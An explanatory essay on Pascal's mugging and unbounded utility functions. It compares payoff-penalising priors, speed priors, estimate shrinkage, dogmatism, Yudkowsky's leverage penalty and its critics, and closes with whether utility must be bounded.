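Like Manfred's prior, this one violates the floor premise of the 2007 theorem, because a program that calculated a positive lower bound on the probability of each hypothesis could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose that utility equals output, and let T(n) be a program that runs program n and then prints the number of steps n took. If r(T(n)) is the lower bound on the probability of T(n), then the payoff of T(n) is at most c/r(T(n)), where c is a whole number no smaller than 1/Z. We could therefore run program n for that many steps and, if it was still running, conclude that it would never halt.

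A computer can still approximate the weights 2^(−i)/(1 + mᵢ) from below. Its estimate for program i is 0 until the program has halted on every action, and then jumps to the exact value.

This prior would also help an agent that has to approximate expected utility. Ignoring the common factor 1/Z, program i can change the estimated value of an action by at most 2^(−i) if it is still running, however large the number it eventually prints. Once every program among the first 50 that will ever halt has done so, the remaining programs together can change the estimate by at most 2^(−50). The agent cannot tell when it has reached that point, but if one action is better than another, the agent eventually prefers the better one and never switches back (derived here).

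### Penalising computation time

The speed prior penalises computation time, without reference to utility. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber asks which universes we should expect if a "Great Programmer" with limited resources computes them all in the most efficient way. In phase i, the efficient method runs every program of ℓ bits, for each ℓ up to i, for 2^(i−ℓ) steps. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so he makes it half as probable. The resulting prior reflects his postulate that the total probability of everything too slow to compute within t steps should be inversely proportional to t.

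In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) propose a variant in which the penalty is easier to see. A program of ℓ bits that takes t steps to output a string adds 2^(−ℓ)/t to the string's probability, instead of the 2^(−ℓ) it adds under the Solomonoff prior. They prove that the total probability of all strings that require more than t steps is at most 1/t.

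Neither work discusses utility, but the consequence for expected utility is easy to derive. Suppose that a hypothesis is a program that halts and prints an outcome, and that its payoff is never more than c times the number of steps it takes. Each term is then at most

(2^(−ℓ)/t) · c·t = c·2^(−ℓ)

and the terms add up to at most c, because the weights 2^(−ℓ) of prefix-free programs add up to at most 1. If simulating 3↑↑↑↑3 people takes at least 3↑↑↑↑3 steps, the mugger's threat loses its force, and the agent's beliefs don't depend on what it values.

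The guarantee fails if utility can be high after little computation. Suppose an outcome is a number written in binary and its utility is that number. A short program can print a 1 followed by k zeros in at most about k² steps, and it needs about 2 log k bits to specify k. The speed prior gives this outcome a weight of at least 1/(C·k⁴) for some constant C, while its utility is 2^k, so the expected utility diverges. For k = 100, the program prints 101 digits, and the outcome has a utility of about 10^30. If the number were written in tally marks instead, printing it would take at least as many steps as its utility, and the expected utility would be finite.

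The speed prior penalises the computation that produces an outcome, but not the computation the utility function uses to interpret it. It therefore prevents divergence for an agent that values simulated lives, but not for one that values the balance on its bank statement.

Worlds that never end are a borderline case even when utility is proportional to computation. Schmidhuber describes a random procedure that samples from his prior. It tosses a coin until the first head and, if that comes on toss i, allows 2^i steps of computation, halving the remaining time whenever the program requests another bit. He notes that the expected running time is infinite, because every term of the sum ½·2 + ¼·4 + ⅛·8 + … is 1, as in the St. Petersburg game. An endless world that produces one unit of utility per step until its time runs out therefore has infinite expected utility. If its total utility grew only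 as the square root of its running time, the expectation would be about 2.4 (derived here). Halting programs avoid this divergence because each counts only once, with a weight of 1/t, while an endless world can stop at any duration.

The speed prior also commits the agent to beliefs about physics. Schmidhuber infers from it that the universe has a probability of at most 2^(−n) of lasting 2^n times longer than it has lasted so far. He also predicts that apparently random events, such as the decay of a neutron, follow a short and fast algorithm that nobody has found yet. An agent that adopted the prior only to make its expected utilities converge would have no independent reason to believe either claim.

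The speed prior predicts well in worlds that are easy to compute. Filan and colleagues show that a predictor using their version makes about log n errors, up to a constant factor, on the first n symbols of any sequence computable in polynomial time. Their prior is computable, but not in polynomial time.

### Smaller hypothesis spaces

Leaving out some hypotheses, the option de Blanc mentions, allows expected utility to converge but does not guarantee it. If finitely many hypotheses remain, each with a finite payoff, every expected utility is finite. If infinitely many remain, the theorem no longer applies, but the sum can still diverge.

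For example, suppose the only hypotheses are worlds 1, 2, 3, …, and world k gives utility 2^k whatever the agent does. If world k has probability 3/4^k, the expected utility is 3/2 + 3/4 + 3/8 + … = 3. If it has probability 1/(k(k + 1)), the probabilities still add up to 1, but the terms 2^k/(k(k + 1)) grow without limit, so the expected utility diverges. The Solomonoff weights, rescaled over this list, behave like the second prior, because k can be described in few bits. Even with so few hypotheses, the expected utility converges only if the prior falls steeply enough with k.

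Restricting the hypotheses makes a payoff penalty easier to apply. If every program on a computable list is certain to halt, as with the bounded-loop programs discussed earlier, the agent can run each one, find mᵢ and calculate the program's weight in advance.

Any such list has to stop somewhere, and where it stops may be arbitrary. Filan and colleagues point this out in a 1989 method by Vladimir Vovk, which requires the user to choose limits on program size and running time beforehand. The method succeeds only for worlds within those limits. Filan and colleagues' speed prior needs no such choice and can learn any world computable in polynomial time. So where both make the sum converge, a gradual penalty seems better than a strict limit, because evidence can overcome the penalty.

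### Shrinking extreme estimates

Some people reach a similar penalty from ordinary experience with estimates. In the GiveWell post *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, criticised donors who rank charities by explicit expected-value formulas. He thought this was a basic mistake because many of the inputs are guesses and the formula treats them like measurements. The LessWrong copy of the post presents the argument as a new solution to Pascal's mugging.

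His remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior over how much good actions usually do. Suppose that this prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that an estimate of X has an error with standard deviation s. The standard Bayesian calculation then gives an adjusted value of

X/(1 + s²)

A well-tested intervention with an estimate of 2 and an error of 0.5 has an adjusted value of 1.6. A speculative one with an estimate of 10 and an error of 10 falls to about 0.1, and one with an estimate of 1,000 and an error of 1,000 falls to about 0.001. If the error grows in proportion to the estimate, a more extravagant claim gets a lower adjusted value. *My notes on why we can't take expected value estimates*, a reader's summary, describes this as a general defence against arguments that seem intuitively wrong and have little evidence behind them.

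Karnofsky also allows a log-normal prior, under which the natural logarithm of an action's value follows a bell curve. Its tail is heavier but still far too thin to cause divergence. If the bell curve has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the probability that an action is worth more than 10^30 is about 10^(−1038).

Critics replied that a bell curve is a poor model for reducing the risk of human extinction, which is an either-or matter. Karnofsky answered that his prior is about an action's overall merit compared with other actions, including its indirect effects, not about the chance of any particular event. This makes the argument more plausible as practical advice but leaves open where the prior comes from.

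An agent can't learn this penalty from life experience alone. If it starts with a Solomonoff prior, it still gives too much weight to enormous payoffs after any number of uneventful years, so its distribution over the value of actions never becomes thin-tailed like Karnofsky's. His adjustment solves the problem only for an agent that, in effect, started with a prior that penalises large payoffs.

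### The case for dogmatism

Some people defend this initial scepticism openly. Their opponents call it dogmatism, because it means being almost certain that the mugger is lying or mistaken.

*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends risking arbitrarily great gains at arbitrarily long odds for an enormous prize. A timid theory permits passing up arbitrarily great gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Any theory that is neither reckless nor timid allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

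Defenders of dogmatism on the Effective Altruism Forum accept the result but point out that it concerns what to do given particular probabilities, and that an agent can choose a prior that rarely produces them. They propose that the probability of a scenario should fall in proportion to the size of the effect the agent could have in it, and that infinite effects should have probability zero. Such an agent could still take a long shot on good evidence. For instance, it would vote if it had one chance in N of deciding an election that matters to N people. But it would ignore an argument that relied only on the impossibility of ruling something out.

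A penalty exactly proportional to the size of the effect is not enough for convergence. If an effect of size 2^k has probability 2^(−k) for every k, expected utility diverges, as in the St. Petersburg game. The prior must also penalise complexity, as the factor 2^(−i) does in the construction above, or fall slightly faster than the effect grows.

Critics see dogmatism as motivated reasoning, because it derives beliefs about the world from a wish to avoid certain decisions. Its defenders reply that the same objection applies to Occam's razor. If an agent considers all sequences of 100 coin tosses equally likely, it learns nothing about the last toss from 99 heads in a row. To learn anything, it has to assume in advance that regular sequences are more probable, and people accept this assumption because they can't do without it.

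The comparison with Occam's razor is weaker than it looks, because a preference for simplicity is useful whatever the agent wants, while a payoff penalty has to fit a particular utility function. As one critic on the forum pointed out, many other assumptions would also make learning possible, so usefulness alone doesn't justify choosing even Occam's razor over the alternatives. But the dogmatist only needs to show that the penalty is as defensible as other priors, and the comparison gives that claim some support, since Solomonoff's prior also depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine.

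### Beliefs that depend on values

Under a payoff-penalising prior, two agents with identical evidence can disagree about facts because they want different things. Suppose two equally complex hypotheses fit the evidence, one describing a universe with 10^10 happy lives and the other a universe with 10^22. An agent whose utility is the number of happy lives considers the smaller universe about a trillion times more likely. An agent that cares only about its own comfort may consider the two equally likely.

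The same thing can happen to a single agent. Adding a constant to a utility function changes none of the preferences it represents, but it can reverse the agent's beliefs. Suppose that world A gives a utility of 0 and world B gives 1,000,000 whatever the agent does, and that both have the same complexity. The prior favours A by 1,000,001 to 1. If we subtract 1,000,000 from every utility, A gives −1,000,000 and B gives 0, so the prior favours B by the same odds (derived here).

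This reversal disappears if the penalty uses 1 + sᵢ in place of 1 + mᵢ, where sᵢ is the difference between the best and worst payoffs that hypothesis i predicts for the available actions. Adding a constant to all utilities then no longer affects the prior, and worlds A and B are equally likely because the agent's choice makes no difference in either. The expected utilities may diverge again, but Colyvan's rule, which compares actions by the expected difference in their payoffs, always gives a finite answer because each term in that difference is smaller in size than 2^(−i)/Z (derived here). Like the leverage penalty, which has a separate justification, this penalty falls only on hypotheses in which the agent's choice matters a great deal.

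The agent's beliefs still depend on its values, though. Multiplying every utility by 1,000 changes those beliefs, and a prior designed for one utility function may fail for another. For example, if the prior penalises payoffs by dividing by 1 + U, the expected value of U² diverges, because U² divided by 1 + U is roughly U, with no penalty left on it (derived here).

Each term P(i)·Uᵢ(a) equals 2^(−i)/Z multiplied by Uᵢ(a)/(1 + mᵢ). An agent with this prior therefore makes the same initial choices as one with an ordinary complexity prior whose utilities, within each hypothesis, are scaled down to lie between −1 and 1. Evidence multiplies both agents' weights by the same factors, so their later choices agree too. An observer who saw only the agent's choices could not tell whether it disbelieved in large payoffs or cared less about them than it claimed (derived here).

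### What the agent pays if the payoff is real

A payoff penalty makes the agent slower to learn about a world in which large payoffs really exist. Filan and colleagues use a loss bound that Hutter proved for the Solomonoff prior, and they note that it holds for any prior. In a deterministic world where someone who knew the truth would make no errors, the expected number of wrong predictions is at most 2 ln(1/w), where w is the prior probability of the true hypothesis. With Solomonoff weights and a payoff penalty, this is at most

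2K·ln 2 + 2 ln(1 + m)

where K is the complexity of the true hypothesis and m its largest payoff. The penalty accounts for the second part.

For a hypothesis of 1,000 bits, the first part of the bound is about 1,386 errors. A payoff of 10^30 adds at most 138 more, which is a small increase. A payoff of 3↑↑↑3 adds about twice its natural logarithm, which is still enormous, because 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes and taking the logarithm removes only one level. For worlds with payoffs that large, the bound no longer guarantees anything useful.

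Suppose such an agent receives a reward of 1, then 2, then 4, and that the doubling will stop at some unknown point. If it stops after s doublings, the total is 2^(s+1) − 1, so the penalty gives this hypothesis a weight of 1/2^(s+1). If we treat the possible stopping points as equally complex, the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 after each doubling that it was the last. It still assigns 1/2 after a hundred doublings, when it has received more than 10^30 units. A Solomonoff predictor would have recognised the pattern long before then (derived here).

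Evidence can sometimes overcome a tiny prior easily. Karnofsky's example is a random whole number between 1 and 10^100. Any particular number has a prior probability of 10^(−100), but if someone generates a number and reports it, a listener considers that number more likely than not. The report is good evidence because a false report could have named any of the other numbers, and so would have been very unlikely to name this one. The mugger's claim is much weaker evidence, because someone inventing an impressive threat would be quite likely to choose 3↑↑↑↑3, so the claim does little to overcome its low prior.

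### Finite values without a best action

If an agent has finitely many actions, at least one always has the highest expected utility. If it has infinitely many, there may be no best action, even if every expected utility is finite. For example, suppose the agent can name any whole number and, in one possible world, receives a payoff equal to that number.

The earlier definition of mᵢ gives this world probability zero, because its payoffs have no largest value. The agent could name 1, 2, 3 and so on up to a million, receive each sum, and still be certain that the payments have an upper limit. To avoid this, we can define mᵢ as the largest payoff that hypothesis i predicts for only the first i actions. Each action still has a finite expected utility, since mᵢ leaves out its payoff for only the finitely many hypotheses numbered below it. The world that pays any number the agent names now has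 some positive probability w.

If utility is never below −M, naming the number n has an expected utility of at least w·n − M. Each value is finite, but the values have no upper limit, so for any number the agent considers, some larger number is better by any chosen margin. Even if w is one in a trillion, naming 10^100 has an expected utility of at least 10^88 − M (derived here).

An agent with only a few keys runs into the same problem over time if it can type a number one digit at a time and press Enter to collect the payment. One more 9 always makes the number about ten times larger, but an agent that keeps typing forever collects nothing. No policy is best, as in the earlier example of the agent that always gains by waiting one more step, and the continuity condition in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* excludes this case too. With a deadline, the agent would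 have only finitely many policies, so one would be best. That policy might well be to press 9 until the last moment and then Enter.

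## Is it improbable that one person could affect vast numbers of others?

The main reason to adopt a payoff-penalising prior is to keep expected utilities finite. In a comment on *Pascal's Mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson suggested a penalty with an independent justification. If one person decides the fate of N others, few people can be in that position, so the chance that you are one of them is about 1/N. Yudkowsky named this a leverage penalty and examined it in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), where he calls Hanson's rationale by far the best he has heard.

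### Counting who can be responsible

Yudkowsky supports the penalty with a counting argument. Suppose that at most ten people share responsibility for any one decision, and that at most ten decisions determine how well any one life goes. There are then at most 100 shares of responsibility for each person's fate, and at most 100M in a world of M people. Someone who decides the fate of X people holds X shares, so at most 100M/X people can be in that position. The probability that a randomly chosen person is one of them is therefore at most 100/X. The choice of ten is arbitrary, and another number would change only the constant.

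Now take the mugger's offer to save N people. Suppose your ordinary doubt about his magic powers and his honesty puts the chance that he is telling the truth at 10^(−20). With the leverage penalty, the expected number of lives saved is

10^(−20) · (1/N) · N = 10^(−20)

The expected number of lives saved is the same whether the number of people at stake is a thousand, a googolplex (10^(10^100)) or 3↑↑↑3. If five dollars given to an ordinary charity saves a thousandth of a life, the charity is the better choice by a factor of 10^17.

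Smaller offers don't need the penalty. Yudkowsky thinks complexity alone is enough to dismiss an offer to save a googol people (10^100), because a full description of the mugger's home universe and motives would probably take more than 332 bits, and 2^(−332) is about 10^(−100). This doesn't work for a googolplex people, since nobody thinks the description takes a googol bits.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post proposed cases that a count of people misses. In one, a madman threatens to lock you in a spaceship or a pocket dimension for 3↑↑↑3 years. Only one person is at stake, so counting people gives no penalty. Yudkowsky also has a version that counts causal nodes, roughly the separate events that make up a world. That version does penalize the threat, because nearly all the events of your life would happen during the imprisonment, and an event picked at random is very unlikely to be the one on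 which the rest depend. Another reader imagined a single moment of pleasure 3↑↑↑3 times as intense as an ordinary good experience. Counting nodes gives no penalty there unless more intense pleasure takes more nodes.

### Why the sum becomes finite

A leverage penalty is too weak without a complexity penalty. In one of Yudkowsky's dialogues, the mugger offers to save 3↑↑↑3 people for five dollars, and the listener gives this a probability of exactly 1/3↑↑↑3, so the offer saves one life in expectation. The listener then asks whether the mugger would save one five-hundredth as many people for a penny. This smaller offer is 500 times more probable, so it also saves one life in expectation, and the listener pays the penny.

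Every N adds one life in the same way, so the sum diverges, as it did with a penalty exactly proportional to the payoff.

Yudkowsky says that the sum should converge if the agent combines both penalties, and a short calculation confirms it (derived here). Suppose that utility is linear in lives, so that a world's utility is the sum of the utilities of the lives in it. Let N(h) be the number of people whose fate depends on the agent's choice under hypothesis h, and let c be the most that the choice can change the utility of one life. Switching from action b to action a then changes utility by at most c·N(h). Give h the prior probability 2^(−K(h))/(Z·N(h)), where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The term for h in the comparison between a and b has a size of at most

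(2^(−K(h)) / (Z·N(h))) · c·N(h) = c·2^(−K(h))/Z

N(h) cancels, so the terms add up to at most c/Z. Hypotheses under which the agent's choice affects nobody need no penalty, because their terms are zero.

This makes the difference in expected utility between two actions finite, and Colyvan's rule requires only that. The expected utility of a single action may still be infinite, because the penalty doesn't apply to worlds with 3↑↑↑3 happy people whom the agent can't affect.

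The calculation also depends on utility being linear in lives. If utility grew as the square of the number of people affected, a factor of N(h) would remain in each term and the sum would diverge again. However, the penalty depends only on the number of people affected, so two agents with different values would hold the same beliefs, unlike agents whose priors penalise payoffs directly.

### Evidence that can't persuade

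A claim with a prior of 1/N needs log₂ N bits of evidence to reach even odds, meaning evidence that is N times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Yudkowsky estimates that about a megabit per second of visual information gets through the brain's early processing. In the table, every one of those bits is assumed to count as a full bit of evidence (derived here).

| People affected | Bits needed for even odds | Time at a megabit per second |
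|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 33 | 33 microseconds |
| 10^80 | 266 | 0.27 milliseconds |
| 10^(10^15) | 3.3 × 10^15 | about 105 years |
| a googolplex | 3.3 × 10^100 | about 10^87 years |

An ordinary doubt of 10^(−20) would add 66 bits to each row, which makes no difference to the last two.

In a story by Yudkowsky, a mugger offers to save a googolplex people for five dollars. The listener refuses, reasoning that the prior probability of one person affecting that many others is about one in a googolplex. The sky then tears open, and a giant image of the mugger appears beside a green button that will save everyone. The listener still refuses, because nothing they could see would be strong enough evidence to overcome that prior. Yudkowsky calls this person a Pascal's Muggle, after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books.

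Yudkowsky puts the strongest evidence a person could gather in a century at 10^(10^26) to 1, far short of a googolplex to 1. He intends this as an absurdly generous upper limit, and he assumes that each bit a person receives has at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong. One reader objected that a bit of sensory data can carry far more than one bit of evidence, since nothing in probability theory stops an agent from giving the sight of a torn sky a prior probability of 1/3↑↑↑3. A single glance would then exceed Yudkowsky's limit, but human eyes and brains aren't reliable enough for that.

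Yudkowsky adds an example about a physicist because the mugger is easy to dislike. The physicist discovers simple equations that account exactly for dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. Her colleague notices that, if the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to create about a googolplex people. People alive now could prevent that future by destroying themselves, so we would have leverage over a googolplex lives. He therefore concludes that the equations must be wrong, however well they fit the data.

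Strictly, the penalty applies to the combination of the equations and our early position. The colleague could accept the equations if he concluded that he was not living on an early Earth, perhaps because he was hallucinating or in a simulation (derived here). That is hardly a more reasonable response to a paper about dark energy than rejecting the equations.

At the scale of the visible universe, the penalty causes no such trouble. Yudkowsky supposes very loosely that the galaxies we can reach might one day support 10^80 centuries of life, and that the fate of all of it depends on the roughly 10^11 humans who have ever lived. The penalty makes it about 10^(−68) likely that a given century of life belongs to one of those humans. Overcoming this takes only 226 bits of evidence, which a look around the room provides if such experiences are unique to Earth. The penalty therefore allows an agent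 to believe that it is important, as long as its experiences are at least as rare, in its own picture of the universe, as the leverage it thinks it has.

The mugger's story can't meet this requirement. If he is telling the truth, the universe contains at least a googolplex people, and some of them will see torn skies by chance. If there are 3↑↑↑3 people, nearly everyone who thinks they can save that many is hallucinating. This is a reason to ignore the evidence, but it assumes that the universe would contain all those mistaken people.

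### Paying in proportion to the evidence

Yudkowsky later noticed that the Muggle need not be so stubborn. Suppose the torn sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest. The probability that he can save 3↑↑↑3 people then rises from 1/3↑↑↑3 to 10^9/3↑↑↑3, so the expected number of lives saved is a billion. The listener pays while remaining practically certain that the mugger is lying, and would respond the same way to an offer to save 3↑↑↑4 people, since only the strength of the evidence matters.

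That dialogue leaves out ordinary doubt. If we include the earlier factor of 10^(−20) for it, evidence of a billion to one raises the expected number of lives saved to only 10^(−11), and the listener should still refuse. To compete with a charity that saves a thousandth of a life for five dollars, the mugger needs evidence of about 10^17 to 1, or 57 bits (derived here). Under the rule, enough evidence can still justify paying, and the amount required is attainable.

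Yudkowsky found the reasoning "overly clever". He was nervous about someone handing over money while assigning a probability of 10^9/3↑↑↑3 to its doing any good. In his own dialogue, he pays and admits that his prior must have been wrong. He argues that an agent with limited computing power can't work out everything its beliefs imply. It may give a theorem a probability of 50%, then raise that probability after seeing a lemma that makes the proof obvious. In the same way, strong evidence for something supposedly impossible can show that the agent calculated its prior badly.

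The mugger then argues that if the torn sky would persuade Yudkowsky, he must already give the story a probability of at least 10^(−10^26), which is more than enough to justify payment. Yudkowsky answers that the mugger has to show him the evidence and can't merely ask him to imagine it. He admits that this reply is incoherent and only partly specified.

Alex Mennen, a LessWrong contributor, objected to this answer in 2017. Suppose you give the sky tearing open a probability of 10^(−12), and would believe the mugger with a probability of 1/1000 if it happened. Then you already give his story a probability of at least 10^(−15). If your probability is instead 1/3↑↑↑3, the chance that evidence will ever rightly raise it to 10^(−15) is at most 10^15/3↑↑↑3. Limited computing power doesn't justify the inconsistency once you have done this calculation. The comparison with the lemma also fails, because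 thinking of a lemma is enough to change your mind about a theorem, whereas Yudkowsky doesn't change his probability when he only imagines the sky tearing open.

Mennen also describes a test of whether people hold the penalty. After tearing the sky open, the mugger mentions that if his story is true, then so is some unrelated and fairly unlikely claim X. Later, a third party offers you a bet on X at good odds. Most people would now think X more likely than before. But someone with a leverage prior would still be sure that the mugger was lying, and so would have no reason to.

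This criticism seems right about coherence. Nobody has to assign a probability as low as 1/3↑↑↑3 just to make the probabilities add up to 1, since no human could consider anywhere near that many separate hypotheses. Yudkowsky's other reason for assigning such low probabilities is that expected utilities won't converge otherwise, but that is a reason only for someone who keeps utility linear in lives.

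### Refusing as a policy

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing two days after Mennen, agreed with Yudkowsky about refusing the mugger in the alley and paying once the sky opened. But even before the sky opens, his probability that the mugger is genuine is much higher than five in a googolplex. He thinks the leverage penalty is a crude hack that gets the right behaviour from the wrong part of the theory.

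Mowshowitz argues that a choice reveals a general rule, and other people respond to the rule. Robbers carry guns because people hand their wallets to robbers with guns. If people also paid robbers who pointed bananas, robbers would point bananas. Likewise, a person who pays for huge unsupported claims will attract more of them. Once the sky has opened, the mugger has clearly spent more than five dollars' worth of effort, so paying him doesn't encourage low-effort imitations. Mowshowitz would treat claims about 3↑↑↑3 and 3↑↑↑↑3 people alike if the only support for the number was someone's word.

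Refusing to pay so as not to attract liars works well against ordinary fraud. But as a commenter replied, the inconvenience of attracting liars is tiny compared with 3↑↑↑3 lives at any reasonable probability. Another added that someone who really valued lives that way would keep paying every liar and be desperate for more money when it ran out.

Mowshowitz answered that his rule also affects similar agents elsewhere, including those in the mugger's other simulations, and that they can't all have the chance to save 3↑↑↑3 people. He suggested that about one life per person is a reasonable limit on their total impact. This is the same counting argument Hanson made, so the defence reintroduces the leverage penalty it was meant to replace.

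A rule about strangers can't make the sums converge in any case, because they diverge without any mugger.

### Does the Solomonoff prior already contain the penalty?

Nobody would have to add the leverage penalty by hand if it followed from simplicity. A reader of *Pascal's Muggle* suggested that it resembles the complexity penalty for locating yourself among all the possibilities. In Solomonoff's scheme, a hypothesis has to predict the agent's own observations, so a program that simulates a universe must also specify whose observations to print. If the universe has N inhabitants, specifying one of them by number usually takes about log₂ N bits, which multiplies the program's weight by about 1/N.

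The argument holds for typical inhabitants, but some positions have short descriptions. In a list of a million people, most numbers take about 20 bits to specify, while number 1 takes hardly any. Someone who decides everyone else's fate is in a position that is easy to describe. A program can print the observations of "the person beside the button", and the routine that finds this person needn't get longer as N grows.

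The Solomonoff prior can't penalize influence over vast numbers of people strongly enough. If we change the earlier program that simulates m↑↑↑m happy lives so that the agent's next action decides whether they are happy, the program becomes only slightly longer. For large m, its weight is therefore still far more than 1/(m↑↑↑m) (derived here).

An agent could impose the penalty as a separate rule, by giving each universe a weight of 2^(−K) and dividing it equally among the inhabitants. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* lists this option as Solomonoff's prior plus the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were a random observer in your world. Yudkowsky imagines something similar when he asks what kind of reality would make both penalties true. Every computable universe would exist, simpler ones would have a larger share of reality, and each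 universe would divide its share among its causal nodes. He calls what they share "magical reality fluid" to avoid mistaking his confusion for an explanation. Equal division works only for finitely many nodes, so an infinite universe would have to divide its share unequally, and he doesn't know how.

Another worry in the notes is that the penalty works only if whatever has moral worth is also an agent. Suppose a universe contains one observer and a googolplex creatures that can suffer but don't count as observers. You couldn't have been one of those creatures, so the chance that you are the one who decides their fate is 1, and the penalty disappears even though the stakes are just as large. Counting nodes removes this exception, but then a person has to reason as if they might have been any event in the universe, which is hard to make sense of.

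### More copies of the agent

In his deeper objection, Mennen grants the linear view of utility and asks what policy it implies. He uses updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy that looks best before it has seen any evidence, on behalf of every copy of itself that will follow that policy.

Suppose there are 3↑↑↑3 copies of you. A powerful being disguised as an ordinary stranger asks one of them for five dollars, and will kill all the others if that copy refuses. None of the other copies ever experiences anything similar. This story is very unlikely, but it does not depend on a coincidence in which copy the being chose, because all the copies share one policy. There is therefore no reason to think its probability is as low as 1/3↑↑↑3, and a policy of paying seems overwhelmingly better than one of refusing.

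Readers replied that another story is much more probable, in which there are just as many copies but only frauds make such offers. Suppose this second story has a probability of 1/2 and the original 10^(−30), and that one copy in 10^10 meets a fraud if the second story is true. Paying then costs an expected 2.5 × 10^(−10) dollars per copy and saves an expected 10^(−30) lives per copy. That is 2.5 × 10^20 dollars per life saved, so the policy should be to refuse (the numbers were calculated for this report).

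In Mennen's second post, the verdict on the mugger depends on which hypothesis comes last. The next hypothesis in the sequence has (3↑↑↑3)² copies, of whom 3↑↑↑3 meet a genuine being, each controlling the fate of 3↑↑↑3 others. It takes only slightly longer to describe, but the stakes are 3↑↑↑3 times larger, so paying is right again. The one after that has (3↑↑↑3)² copies who all meet frauds, which makes refusing right. The next pair has (3↑↑↑3)³ copies. Mennen compares asking whether to pay with asking whether 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … equals 0 or 1.

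Hanson's argument does not limit how many lives a policy can save, because it does not restrict the size of the population. Suppose a universe contains M copies of you, and one in N of them can save N lives by paying, which respects his limit. If every copy follows a policy of paying, M/N copies each save N lives, for a total of M. The leverage penalty cancels N, but the total still grows with M (derived here).

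A defender could avoid this by considering one copy's action and giving that copy a 1/N chance of having the leverage. Mennen replies that this conflicts with linear utility. Suppose it is equally likely that one person exists or that two do, and everyone can bet on which. If each person wins 1 when there are two people and loses x when there is one, the expected total is ½·2 − ½·x, which is positive for any x below 2. So an agent who adds up everyone's gains should bet on the two-person world at odds of up to 2 to 1.

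The self-sampling assumption gives each world a probability of 1/2, so an agent who considers only its own bet would refuse to risk 1.5 to win 1. Yet if everyone accepted, their expected total gain would be 0.25 (derived here). The self-indication assumption, which weights worlds in proportion to the number of observers in them, correctly recommends accepting. But under this assumption, the probability that a mugger is honest is a ratio of two expected numbers of people, which is undefined when the expected population is infinite.

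Mennen also rejects some readers' view that they should just pay. Linear utility doesn't favour paying, because the sum doesn't converge whether they pay or not. He now thinks his first post was wrong to draw a conclusion from a few salient possibilities. He grants that the sum would converge if the observers in every universe shared a fixed total weight, as in Yudkowsky's picture, but utility would then be bounded.

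So the penalty works as a formula that an agent applies to its own actions, but the rarity of influential positions doesn't justify it. Rarity limits how many people can have that influence, but the divergence also comes from not knowing how many people there are.

### Soares and Christiano on large universes

The same question came up in an exchange between Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher. Christiano's LessWrong post on impossibility results for unbounded utilities assumes that an agent has preferences over every infinite mixture of gambles. Soares replied that one could reject some mixtures, since a long St. Petersburg game might be less probable than its short description suggests, perhaps because of a leverage penalty. He acknowledged that a simplicity prior doesn't contain such a penalty, and that he didn't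 know how to construct one or whether it was a good idea.

Christiano thought a leverage penalty might be appropriate for the claim that one's own decision has a gigantic impact, but not for judging how much a whole universe is worth. If a pivotal decision can affect 3↑↑↑3 people, there can also be 3↑↑↑3 people in ordinary situations, all making similar decisions about what to eat. Together, their decisions have stakes of the same order. Soares agreed.

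Christiano then asked how anyone comes to believe that 10^100 future people depend on choices made now, and why the same reasoning couldn't lead to 3↑↑↑3. Soares accepted that it could. He advised ignoring 3↑↑↑3 happy people until we have reasons to think we affect them like those we already have for 10^50. Christiano pointed out that this isn't a leverage penalty, since under a real one no evidence would ever be enough. Soares said that he wasn't enthusiastic about penalties that simply divide by 3↑↑↑3, and defended only the broader hope that a better theory of how agents fit into their worlds would make enormous gambles improbable.

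Christiano doubted this mainly because he thought our actual uncertainty already resembles a St. Petersburg game. He estimated that universes with 3↑↑↑3 people are only about 2^1000 times less likely than our own, and said he had never heard anyone seriously argue that we should be completely certain the world isn't giant.

He also gave examples that don't depend on strange numbers. A civilisation that could compute using almost no energy might contain 10^100 times more lives than we expect, and he gave that at least a 5% chance. This possibility should dominate our plans. But there might be a 1% chance that such a civilisation also gets exponential returns on the resources it gathers early, which would make expanding quickly more important. There might be a 20% chance that the universe is vastly larger than the part we can reach and full of civilisations like ours, in which case avoiding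 extinction matters more than speed. Each possibility seems to outweigh the one before, and combining them raises the stakes further.

Soares said that this argument moved him a little but didn't convince him. He thought that parts of the universe we can't affect shouldn't influence our choices, and that the laws of physics keep limiting how much anyone can reach or compute. He also suspected that some of the largest possibilities would turn out not to make sense. Bounded utility remained one of his leading guesses.

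Christiano granted that one could plausibly reject his assumption about infinite mixtures, but he thought that something like Hanson's reasoning holds even without a strong penalty. A universe with 3↑↑↑3 people probably also contains a comparable number of "dreamers", who wrongly think that they are making its pivotal decision. If they all make sacrifices because of this belief, their combined losses are on the same scale as the stakes of the real decision, so an agent should act as if it were pivotal only when it has ordinary evidence that it is. Christiano noted that this argument requires some link between moral value and agency, which he found plausible but not obvious.

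The dreamers example settles how to act within a universe of a given size, but not how much weight to give larger universes. Christiano answered that a universe twice as large doesn't seem twice as important, so each life counts for less in a larger one. Soares found that counterintuitive. Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that no satisfying resolution exists for people who think that, for any universe, some larger possible one is vastly more important.

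## Must utility be bounded, and what does a bound cost?

Bounding the utility function, one of Soares's leading guesses, changes the agent's preferences but not its beliefs. By de Blanc's 2007 theorem, if the utility function is computable, expected utilities converge if and only if it is bounded. The only other possibility that leaves beliefs unchanged is an uncomputable utility function, and de Blanc suggested one in 2009.

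### Utility equal to complexity

Let the utility of a sequence of perceptions be its Kolmogorov complexity. This utility has no upper limit, since only finitely many sequences have programs below any given length. De Blanc remarks that every policy still has finite expected utility.

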